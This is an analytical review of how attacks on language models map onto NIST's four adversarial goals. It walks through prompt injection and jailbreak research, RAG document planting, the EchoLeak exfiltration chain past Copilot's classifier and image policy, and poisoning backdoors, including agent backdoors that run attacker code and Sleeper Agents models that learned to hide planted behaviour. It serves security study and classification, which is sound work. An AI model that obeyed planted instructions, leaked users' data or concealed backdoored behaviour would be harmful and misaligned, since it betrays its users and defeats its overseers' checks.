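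Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre have taken a middle course, proposing principles for "safeguard bypass" bounty and disclosure programmes, according to Professional Security. The principles use the procedures of vulnerability disclosure but a different name for the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that both bodies saw promise in new bounty programmes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

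Davies's distinction between universal jailbreaks and single bad replies seems more useful than the one between security and safety. A rude answer that a user worked hard to get may not deserve a bounty, but a method that reliably defeats the restrictions on serious cyber misuse does, because the provider relies on those restrictions as a bank relies on its login page. *Policy Pulse* adds that several companies may need to coordinate their response to a universal jailbreak, so reporting it to one vendor may not be enough.

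A company's choice of category also affects researchers' legal protection. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, 67 per cent of those that mentioned AI promised some protection from legal action, compared with 18 per cent of those that didn't. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to a company that considers it out of scope may have no such promise, even if NIST classifies that kind of attack as misuse enablement.

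## How can one prompting technique serve all four goals?

An attacker who gets a model to follow his instructions can ask for a refusal, a false figure, a private file or a phishing email, and each request serves a different goal in NIST's scheme. All four attacks work because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

### Is it like SQL injection?

The software around a model can put markers between the system prompt, the user's question and any retrieved documents, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they separate. Training makes the model more likely to follow the system prompt than a sentence in a document, but doesn't guarantee it, and attackers look for text that overcomes this tendency.

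Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, which is possible when a website's software pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command. David C called this comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that SQL injection has a proper fix. A programmer can use a parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs that text. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. He therefore thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, and that people with web security experience may wrongly expect a complete fix.

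David C's position is closer to that of Vassilev and colleagues than his title suggests. They compare the flaws rather than the remedies, and they too say designers may need to assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text. The comparison also helps explain why one technique can serve several goals, because SQL injection does the same. David C notes that it can let an attacker extract a database, modify it or run code on the server.

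The comparison is also misleading because a database runs any valid command that the account has permission to run, whether it reads one row or deletes a table, while a model's probability of following an instruction depends on what the instruction asks for. For example, a model that refuses to write threats may still follow a planted instruction to decline a question.

### Choosing the goal separately from the technique

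We can write the attacker's problem as a search. Let *X* be the set of texts he is able to put into the model's input, *y* the model's response, and *g* the behaviour he wants. He looks for the text *x* that gives

max over *x* in *X* of Pr(*y* shows *g* | *x*).

*X* depends on the attacker's capability. In a direct prompting attack, *x* is part of the user's query, while in an indirect prompt injection it is part of content such as a web page or an email. The attacker's goal affects only *g*. Damianakis and Psounis use nearly the same formula for prompt injection, with a classifier that judges whether the response meets the attacker's objective. They treat the request, how the text reaches the model, how the attacker words it and how he found it as separate attributes.

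A program that proposes texts, scores the responses and keeps the best ones can therefore search for any behaviour it can score. If the attacker changes *g* from "says that it can't answer" to "reports healthy cash flow", the same program searches for an integrity violation instead of an availability breakdown.

For example, suppose an attacker can add one document to the store that the analyst's chatbot searches, and the chatbot retrieves it when she asks about a certain firm. He could write four versions:

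| What the planted text asks for | What the analyst sees | NIST's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Decline questions about the firm | An apology and no figure | Availability breakdown |
| Report healthy cash flow | A normal answer with a false figure | Integrity violation |
| Send the other retrieved documents to the attacker | A normal answer, possibly a correct one | Privacy compromise |
| Write a phishing email that the developer forbids, and send it to the firm's customers | Perhaps nothing unusual | Misuse enablement |

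The last version is unusual, because the person who gets past a restriction is normally the system's own user. Here the attacker has no account and exploits somebody else's chatbot. (Like most misuse enablement, this attack also violates integrity.)

The four versions would probably not work equally well. Each succeeds only if the chatbot retrieves the document and the model treats the planted text as an instruction and carries out the request. In an invented example, the chatbot retrieves the document 95 per cent of the time, and the model then treats the text as an instruction 60 per cent of the time. If the model carries out 90 per cent of requests to decline a question but only 20 per cent of requests for a phishing email, the attacks succeed about 51 and 11 per cent of the time, respectively. Some goals may also be impossible in a given system, such as making a chatbot send an email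 when it has no way to send one.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Wolf and others that, under certain assumptions, there is a prompt that can trigger each behaviour to which the model gives a non-zero probability. The prompt may have to be long, and the proof doesn't show how an attacker could find it. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that there are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, so nobody can try them all.

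### One optimiser with several targets

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, tested the range of attacks that one search method could produce. Most earlier research of this kind had concentrated on getting past safety training. The team had full access to the parameters of the model they attacked, Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model that Meta had tuned extensively for safety.

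Most of their attacks used an existing optimiser called GCG, or a slight variant of it. At each step, the optimiser uses the model's internals to find changes to the attack text that should make a target output more likely, then tests a batch of candidates and keeps the best. With 512 candidates per step and 500 to 3,000 steps, one attack could require about 256,000 to 1.5 million tests.

To pursue a different goal, the researchers mainly had to change the target:

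| Target behaviour | Result | Closest NIST goal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a secret system prompt | 90.4% | Privacy compromise |
| Repeat the system prompt and email it to the attacker | 54.7% | Privacy compromise |
| Promise a customer a refund | 100% | Integrity violation |
| Continue generating text | Average reply rose from 128 to 6,019 tokens | Availability breakdown |
| Swear at the user | Up to 100% | Misuse enablement |

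Each percentage is the average share of the target text that appeared across 50 responses, so 90.4 per cent doesn't mean that nine in ten attempts succeeded. The refund is a borderline case. The system prompt prohibited the imaginary car dealer's chatbot from giving refunds, so the attack also got past a technical restriction.

Geiping and colleagues even used the method for opposite purposes. One text made the model keep writing, mostly gibberish, while another made it end the conversation immediately. They point out that a stricter limit on reply length would have helped against the first attack.

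The best attack text depended on the goal. One text for extracting system prompts scored 80 per cent using only non-alphabetic characters, compared with about 70 per cent for examples made from ordinary keyboard characters. An attack text for the refund scored less than 10 per cent under the same restriction, although most unrestricted refund texts scored 100. These are individual examples, but they suggest that a filter on unusual characters could stop one kind of attack and have little effect on another.

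The experiment shows that one search method can serve all four goals. It is weak evidence of success rates today, because the model dates from 2023 and had no outside safeguards, and the attackers had full access to it.

### One kind of planted document

Geiping and colleagues mostly put the attack text in the user's own message. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) put it in a document that a RAG system would retrieve, so the attacker could be a third party. The system retrieved the document only if a question contained a word the attacker had chosen, such as the name of a brand or a celebrity.

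The planted passage had up to three parts. One part made the search step select the passage when the chosen word appeared, and another gave the model a command. An optional string, found by an optimiser similar to GCG, made the model more likely to comply. To change the goal, the researchers changed the command and, where necessary, searched for a new string. One document was enough for an attack, though each goal needed a different one.

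They tested refusals and biased answers on four small models, with 25 questions for each trigger word and three runs. Once the system had retrieved the document, the models refused to answer 67 to 100 per cent of the time in the refusal tests and gave a biased answer 80 to 96 per cent of the time in the bias tests. Retrieval failed for at most 11 per cent of questions.

The refusal rates overstate the attack's effect, because the models also refused 7 to 57 per cent of the same questions without an attack. In the weakest case, the attack raised one model's refusals to questions about Spotify from 57 to 67 per cent. None of the models gave the biased answers without an attack, so the planted document caused nearly all of them.

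Other goals were harder to achieve. The attack made Llama 3 8B use an email tool without being asked 64 per cent of the time and produce a death threat 28 per cent of the time. It made another model insult the user 52 per cent of the time. The insults and threats never appeared without the optimised string, but the email attack worked 55 per cent of the time without it. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that refusals are easy to cause because a RAG system already tends to decline when it is unsure, and that threats are harder because they violate the most important aims of safety training.

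The researchers also attacked Chat with RTX, an Nvidia product that answers questions about files on the user's own computer. They didn't know how its search step worked, but one planted document still made it give a biased answer. Another made it print all the emails it had retrieved. This compromises privacy only if someone other than the emails' owner sees them, so the attacker also needs a way to receive them, such as an email tool.

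Chaudhari and colleagues call all five of their attacks integrity violations because they use the term for any change an attacker makes to the model's output. By that definition, every successful injection violates integrity. Under NIST's scheme, the same attacks fall into different categories. A refusal is an availability breakdown, a biased answer is an integrity violation, and emailing private documents to the attacker is a privacy compromise. The death threat is harder to place because the attacker has bypassed the model's safety training, which fits misuse enablement, but has also used the system against its user.

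### Which goals are easier to achieve?

Success also depended on the goal in later experiments, but they don't give a stable ranking of NIST's four categories. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in industrial documents that models used for work such as procurement, customs classification and quality control. Of 3,000 injection trials, 65.1 per cent succeeded. Attacks that falsified the output did best on every task, with success rates of 74 to 97 per cent. Attacks that broke the required output format and attempts to extract data both succeeded 61 to 71 per cent of the time.

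These aims correspond roughly to integrity, availability and privacy in NIST's terms. A false value may be the easiest to obtain because it fits the task the model is already doing. A model filling in a form has to write a value in each box, so the attacker only has to change which value it writes.

There can be equally large differences within one category. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) attacked web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks and allowed up to 64 attempts at each, revising the injection after failures. Some injections aimed only to change the agent's answer, while others aimed to change something in an application. Both can be integrity violations, but the success rates were very different for some models:

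| Model | Changing the answer | Changing the application |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 83.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was about five times as vulnerable to attacks that change its answers as to attacks that cause unwanted actions, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro the difference was small. Developers may have trained some models to be especially careful about actions, though the results alone can't show this. A company that tested only for unwanted actions would conclude that Claude Sonnet 5 was fairly safe, even though attackers could change its answers on two-fifths of the tasks.

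*BrowseSafe++* also shows how much the search contributes. The original injections succeeded on at most 4 per cent of tasks for any of the seven models tested, while the adapted ones succeeded on 31 to 95 per cent, depending on the model.

Attackers can also try to plant false entries in the memory that an agent keeps between conversations. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), this worked against GPT-5.4 in 42.7 per cent of trials when the entry served commercial manipulation, but in 26.1 per cent when it served data theft or another privacy compromise. The choice of model had a larger effect than the choice of goal. Privacy entries were accepted in 27.3 per cent of trials with DeepSeek V4 and 0.1 per cent (one of 675) with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

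Success can depend on what information the attacker asks for. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested attempts to steal data from agents in a simulated bank. Requests for only a password failed every time on all but one model. On most models, requests for the password and another piece of sensitive data succeeded more often. The goal in both cases was to compromise privacy, so the models were probably reacting to the form of the request.

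The difficulty of an attack also depends on the setting. *Divide and Inject* (2026) found that no single objective was uniformly easier across email, GitHub and Slack. NIST's goals are therefore a poor guide to how difficult an attack will be, and they weren't designed to be one. A tester who tries only one injection for each goal could easily conclude that a system is robust when the injected request was just badly chosen.

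Success rates in experiments also don't show what attackers try to do. In the web scan described earlier, Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 injections meant to extract secret information, and nine of those targeted only the system prompt.

### How a jailbreak differs from a prompt injection

The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are defined by different criteria, though people often use them as synonyms. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's safety training to obtain content that the model learned to refuse. They define prompt injection by how it works, with the attacker's text overriding the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input.

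An attack can therefore be a jailbreak, an injection, or both. Using a role-play story to get forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is no trusted instruction to override. A customer who gets a shop's chatbot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak, because the developer never trained the model to refuse such recommendations. Getting a bank's chatbot to write malware is both, because it overrides the bank's instructions and the model's safety training.

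NIST defines a jailbreak by its technique (direct prompting) as well as its goal. Its definition also covers restrictions set by a system prompt, not only those from safety training. A customer who gets his bank's chatbot to do his homework has therefore jailbroken it by NIST's definition, but has only carried out a prompt injection by Damianakis and Psounis's definition.

NIST also counts a direct prompting attack as a direct prompt injection only if the user's instructions are added to more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. The two schemes agree on this point, because both require something for the injection to override.

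Vassilev and colleagues don't apply their definition of a jailbreak consistently. They later list jailbreaking as a technique for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party. It would be simpler to define a jailbreak only by its goal and say separately whether the attacker was the user or someone else.

### Where NIST's own lists disagree

The NIST report presents its classification in an index, a diagram and the text of its chapter on generative AI. The table below compares the index's entries for generative AI with that chapter. "Both" means the index and the chapter link the technique to the goal, and "neither" means neither does so explicitly.

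| Technique | Availability | Integrity | Privacy | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Index only | Both | Both | Both |
| Indirect prompt injection | Both | Both | Both | Neither |
| Data poisoning, including backdoors | Index only | Both | Index only | Text only |
| Model poisoning | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Fine-tuning circumvention | Neither | Neither | Neither | Text only |
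| Model extraction | Neither | Neither | Text only | Neither |

The index calls direct prompting "prompt injection" and lists it under all four goals. The chapter lists it under only three, omitting availability. The index is right, because Geiping and colleagues used direct prompting to make a model write extremely long replies, which can slow a shared server for other users.

Prompt injection is also the index's only entry under misuse, which leaves out indirect injection. According to the chapter, indirect injection can serve at least three goals: availability, integrity and privacy. "At least" leaves room for a fourth, and indirect injection appears four times in the diagram, which suggests a place for it under each goal. The death threats in *Phantom* also show that a planted document can get past safety training. The missing entry is therefore more likely an oversight than evidence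 that such attacks don't happen.

Other gaps don't involve prompting. The diagram includes fine-tuning circumvention and model extraction, but the index has no entry for fine-tuning circumvention and lists model extraction only under predictive AI. The chapter discusses the extraction of generative models in a section whose identifier in the index is "data extraction". The index also lists an identifier for "training data attacks" under privacy, but it leads to a passage about poisoning. For generative AI, the index lists model poisoning only under supply chain attacks, a heading that doesn't describe a goal.

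The index also mixes techniques with results. For example, its entries under integrity include both prompt injection and "misaligned outputs", which an injection might produce. An incident could easily fit both.

These editorial faults matter because the index isn't only for finding pages. Vassilev says in his slides that NIST introduced it partly so that people could refer to individual attacks precisely and companies could build products that check compliance. A product that followed the index strictly would have no entry under misuse for a planted document that made a chatbot write a phishing email.

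Since 3 June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on page x, where the index begins. The notice, which was still there in November 2026, directs readers to a list of potential changes for a future version but doesn't describe the error. The entries for privacy and misuse are on the next page, so the notice doesn't cover the gaps there.

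## Can poisoned training data or a poisoned model serve the same range of goals?

Researchers have used poisoning to pursue all four of NIST's goals. The evidence is strongest for simple behaviours such as producing gibberish. Attempts to unlock forbidden output have had mixed results, depending on when attackers poison the model and how much control they have over its training.

### A trigger paired with a behaviour

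A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows when its input contains a trigger, such as a rare string of characters. The attacker usually plants it by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger will probably find nothing wrong in testing.

An attacker who prompts a finished model searches for a text that produces the behaviour he wants. An attacker who plants a backdoor works the other way round. He chooses the trigger *t* first, and then changes the model so that, for most inputs *x*,

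A poisoned model is likely to show the behavior the attacker wants when the input contains the trigger, but without the trigger it is about as likely to do so as a clean model.

The choice of trigger *t* does not limit the behaviour *g* that the attacker can aim for. The same made-up word could make the analyst's chatbot produce gibberish, report healthy cash flow, repeat its system prompt or write a phishing email. An investigator who finds the trigger therefore knows the attacker's technique but not the goal.

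Someone also has to put the backdoor's trigger in the input. A user who wants forbidden output can type the trigger himself, but an attacker who wants to deny service to other people has to get it into their requests, perhaps through a web page that their chatbot retrieves. A backdoor attack may therefore require two of the attacker capabilities NIST lists: training data control to plant the backdoor, and query access or resource control to activate it.

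### Four goals in one experiment

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested an attack for each goal under the same conditions. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data with invented conversations between a user and an assistant.

The researchers then turned the models into chatbots using clean data. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe answers, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. An attack counted as persistent if it still had a measurable effect after both steps.

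| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed? | Effect after safety training | Closest NIST goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts | Availability breakdown |
| Repeat the prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models under a handwritten attack | Privacy compromise |
| Prefer a chosen product or false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice | Integrity violation |
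| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers | Misuse enablement |

The gibberish attack was the most effective. It still worked with only 0.001 per cent of the data poisoned, and the poisoned models wrote as well as clean ones when the trigger was absent.

The attack on the model's beliefs has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. It can affect anyone who asks a relevant question, and the attacker has nothing more to do once training ends. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts by comparing the probabilities the model gave to two prepared answers. The comparison shows that the poison shifted the model's preferences, but it doesn't measure how often a user would read the false answer.

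### Why the jailbreak didn't survive

After safety training, the jailbreak trigger still changed the model's output, but often made it incoherent. The attacker wanted help the model was supposed to refuse, but the result was closer to an availability breakdown. Under NIST's scheme, the attempt still counts as misuse enablement.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may not have been capable enough to learn to answer harmful requests coherently, which is harder than learning to produce random characters. They had trained the models on only about 5 per cent of the data normally used for models of this type.

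Safety training also counteracts this behaviour more directly than the others, because it shows the model harmful requests followed by safe replies, which contradicts what the poison taught. Ordinary training conversations have no examples that teach a model not to produce gibberish after a particular rare string. If this explanation is right, clean training is most likely to remove a backdoor when it includes examples that contradict the planted behaviour.

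### Does a larger model need more poisoned documents?

Developers train larger models on more data, so an attacker who needed to poison a fixed share of the data would have to poison more of it to attack a larger model. If that share were 0.1 per cent, attacking a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models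 trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

This roughly agrees with the earlier experiment. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, and Souly and colleagues' attack worked with 420,000 but not with 168,000.

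The number of poisoned documents needed may stay constant because clean documents don't contain the trigger. Adding more clean documents teaches the model more about ordinary text but doesn't contradict the association between the trigger and the gibberish. Larger models also learn more from each example, which helps offset any dilution of the poisoned documents.

Poison without a trigger behaves differently. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much it damages a model's general ability to predict text. They found that the damage Δ approximately follows a power law in the poisoned share of the data ε:

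Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

The constants *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If *a* were 1, adding enough clean data to cut the poisoned share to a tenth of its original value would also cut the damage to a tenth. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, which is the older meaning of an availability attack, therefore has to add more poisoned data as the developer adds clean data, but an attacker who wants gibberish only after a trigger may not have to.

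### How far does the result extend?

Gibberish is convenient to test because researchers can measure it before they turn the model into a chatbot. It is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that success with 250 documents doesn't prove that the same number could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data.

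Souly and colleagues tested two other behaviours on a smaller scale. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and another, planted during fine-tuning, made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. For the harmful requests, this held even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples needed may still differ from one behaviour to another.

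They also didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors survive safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one.

Another objection is that the researchers put the poison straight into the training data. A real attacker has to publish it somewhere, wait for a crawler to collect it and hope that the developer's filters don't remove it. Zhang and colleagues estimated that someone could poison 0.27 per cent of one large dataset through Wikipedia alone. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that earlier work relied too much on established sources like Wikipedia and ignored how developers select their data. They identify public discussion pages as another place to plant poison and propose a method for estimating how much of it gets through. An attacker who needs 250 documents in the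 training data may have to post many more.

### A backdoor that makes an agent act

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder behaviour, in which the backdoor made an agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned each into an agent that operates a computer through text commands.

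With 0.1 per cent poison, the largest model did this in 51 per cent of attempts when the trigger was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on the target company's computers. With 32 attempts at each prompt, it did so at least once on 93 per cent of prompts, compared with 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string. The victim's own request can also contain the file path, in which case the attacker doesn't have to insert it.

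The attack needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. With 250, it never succeeded at any of the three model sizes, and with 2,500 it succeeded at least once on no more than 1.4 per cent of prompts. These runs also don't show that the number of documents needed is constant across model sizes. With 50,000 documents and a rare trigger, the attack succeeded at least once on 0.6 per cent of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest.

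Much of this variation could be chance, since Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each of these tests. When they repeated one of their main tests on the middle-sized model three times, the success rate ranged from 24 to 84 per cent. The results still suggest that making a model take an action useful to the attacker requires much more poisoned data than making it produce gibberish.

The attack is an integrity violation as soon as the agent runs the attacker's program. But the attacker can plant the backdoor first and choose its purpose later, because he can replace the program on his server at any time without modifying the model again. One version might copy the user's files, which compromises privacy, and the next might delete them so that nobody can use the system.

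### Backdoors that unlock forbidden output

An attacker who wants a jailbreak may do better to poison the human ratings of the model's answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest rater who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns from these ratings, and the main model learns from the reward model.

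Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the ratings was enough to corrupt the reward model, cutting its accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75 to 44 per cent when the trigger was present. The main model was much more resistant. About 5 per cent of the ratings, or some 2,100 conversations, had to be poisoned before the trigger reliably made Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters give harmful answers. The rater can't write the main model's answers, so the model has to produce harmful ones itself during training before the reward model can reinforce them.

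Once the attack succeeded, the trigger worked on any request, including harmful topics that the poisoned ratings hadn't covered, so the attacker no longer had to search for a jailbreak. But Rando and Tramèr think poisoning 5 per cent of the ratings may be impractical. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic needed only 3 per cent.

They also suggest that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned examples the model sees, which seems to contradict Souly and colleagues. Their evidence is that two passes through data with 3 per cent poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5 per cent. But showing a model the same examples twice isn't the same as giving it more examples, and they didn't vary the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned ratings fixed, so the two results can both be right.

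Later work suggests that jailbreak backdoors can be made more durable. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor designed to withstand later safety training and report an average success rate of 93.9 per cent on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Backdoors that increase leakage

The prompt-stealing backdoor leaks the model's input, but poisoning can also make a model leak more of its training data. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), the attacker alters the parameters of an existing model and passes it on. If a hospital fine-tunes this model on patient records, the attacker can more easily tell whether a particular record was among them. The paper uses "backdoor" more loosely than usual, because the attack needs no trigger phrase.

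*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) does something similar by poisoning data. The attack targeted one person's social security number in the training data of GPT-2 Small, a very small model by current standards. The poison made the model worse at predicting text close to the secret, so the secret itself stood out. The attack worked best with 100 poisoned samples, and using 500 or 1,000 weakened it by making this effect too strong.

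With 50 samples, the probability of the secret rose from 0.002 to 0.09. The researchers say the attack has very little effect at this level, but it might still be enough to reveal the secret. If 0.09 is the chance of producing the whole number, an attacker with 25 attempts would see it at least once about 90 per cent of the time, but would still have to recognise it.

*RAGLeak* (2026) plants a privacy backdoor in the model that writes a RAG system's answers. On health-care data, the attack succeeded about 90 per cent of the time when 40 per cent of the training examples were poisoned. An outsider who posts documents on the web could hardly poison that large a share, but someone who trains and distributes the model could.

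### Data poisoning and model poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker changes some of the training examples, and an honest developer trains the model on them. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters himself and hands over the result. He may use poisoned examples to do this, so the techniques can look alike. The two attacks differ in the capability the attacker needs, which is training data control for data poisoning and model control for model poisoning.

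An attacker who poisons another developer's data has to avoid attention. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most research therefore assumes a poisoned share of 5 per cent or less, whereas a malicious model builder can poison as much of the data as they like. A defence that works at 5 per cent may fail at 50 per cent. The model builder can also plant a backdoor after safety training, while a backdoor planted through poisoned web data has to survive everything the developer does afterwards.

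This difference affects how to read *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a widely cited experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them. Adversarial training taught the models to hide the backdoored behaviour better.

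Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team planted the backdoors after pre-training, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what a dishonest supplier or employee with access to the model could do, but weaker evidence of what a stranger could do by editing web pages.

The agent backdoor described above shows that poison in pre-training data can persist too. The largest model's success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. That last figure came from poisoning with documents that stated the association as a fact, while sample conversations led to only 3.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues had used sample conversations, which may be another reason why their jailbreak didn't last.

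### Why "supply chain" isn't a goal

Vassilev and colleagues discuss data poisoning and model poisoning together as supply chain attacks. This grouping is useful because few companies make everything they use. A bank may build its chatbot on one supplier's model, which was trained on another supplier's dataset. Poison introduced at either supplier can reach the bank and that supplier's other customers.

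But it names a route, and the bank can't infer the attacker's goal from that. The bank can't infer the route from the damage either, since a false cash-flow figure could come from a poisoned model or from a planted document that didn't involve a supplier. The bank can use the route to work out where to look for the cause and who else may be affected, and the goal to work out what damage to look for.

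The planted document is also easier to deal with, because it affects only the model's input and the bank can delete it. A backdoor stays in the parameters of every copy of the model, so a supplier who removes the poisoned data from the original dataset still has to retrain the model or remove the backdoor some other way.

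## How should an attack that breaks several properties in sequence be classified?

An attacker may break one property of a system to break another. For example, he might make an assistant obey him, which violates its integrity, and then have it send him private files. Vassilev and colleagues call some attacks of this kind a blend of integrity and privacy. That describes them well, but it doesn't help someone who has to classify each incident under a single property.

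In a chain, a single attack breaks several properties on the way to its goal. This raises a different problem from a technique that can serve several goals. For example, Microsoft has described two flaws in Copilot, its workplace assistant, in almost the same words, as command injection. One, in STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), let an attacker obtain information, while the other, listed by the security company Intruder, let an attacker tamper with information. Each flaw is easy to classify once we know what it allowed.

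### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's internal data by sending an employee an email. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that had used it.

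*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. The attacker can't query Copilot, which only the company's staff can use, but he can email an employee. His email looks like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions lets it through. The email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot about her work and Copilot retrieves it along with internal documents.

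Copilot then follows the instructions in the email. It picks out sensitive information, adds it to the web address of an image, and puts the image in its answer without mentioning the email. The chat program loads the image automatically, and the request carries the information to the attacker. A filter that removed outside links and a policy that allowed images only from approved addresses should also have prevented this, but the attack got past both. It got past the policy by sending the request through an approved Microsoft service.

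| Step | What the attacker gains | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Control of text that Copilot may read | Resource control, which is a capability |
| The classifier accepts the email | A way past the first safeguard | Integrity violation (of the classifier) |
| Copilot obeys the email | An answer that serves him | Integrity violation (of Copilot) |
| The chat program requests the image | The company's data | Privacy compromise |

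The attack compromises privacy only when the data leaves. Copilot doesn't compromise privacy by reading internal files, because the employee has permission to see them. If the chat program had refused to load the image, the attack would have compromised only integrity, even though the attacker was trying to compromise privacy.

Something similar could happen with an earlier Copilot flaw that *Trust No AI* (2024) describes. A researcher reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. A malicious email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the employee still had to click. If she didn't, Copilot had obeyed the attacker and the data had gone nowhere. (This case also makes Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known injection to extract data from a production system look too broad. The narrower claim in their title, that it was the first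 to do so without a click, is easier to defend.)

The last two safeguards were ordinary web software. NIST would leave a flaw in a link filter to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, so the attack chain, which starts within the scope of adversarial machine learning, ends partly outside it.

### Two scores for one flaw

Security teams often rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each a score from 0 to 10. It rates the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, so it offers a check on the classification above. Microsoft scored EchoLeak, and so did the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. The copy of the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, has both sets of ratings:

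| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

Scope is "changed" if a flaw in one component does damage beyond that component's authority. The scorers agree about the final loss but disagree about scope and about whether the step that enabled that loss counts as damage to integrity.

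NIST therefore seems to hold two positions. Under the definition in its report on adversarial machine learning, Copilot violated integrity when it followed the attacker's instructions, but NIST's vulnerability database records no effect on integrity. Both can be right, because CVSS rates effects on information and EchoLeak changed none of the company's files. Neither NIST nor Microsoft explains its ratings. Microsoft's "low" seems slightly better to me than "none", because an outsider shaped the answer the employee received and Copilot concealed the answer's source.

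The formula shows how much the disagreement matters. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, give the part that combines the three properties as

impact = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

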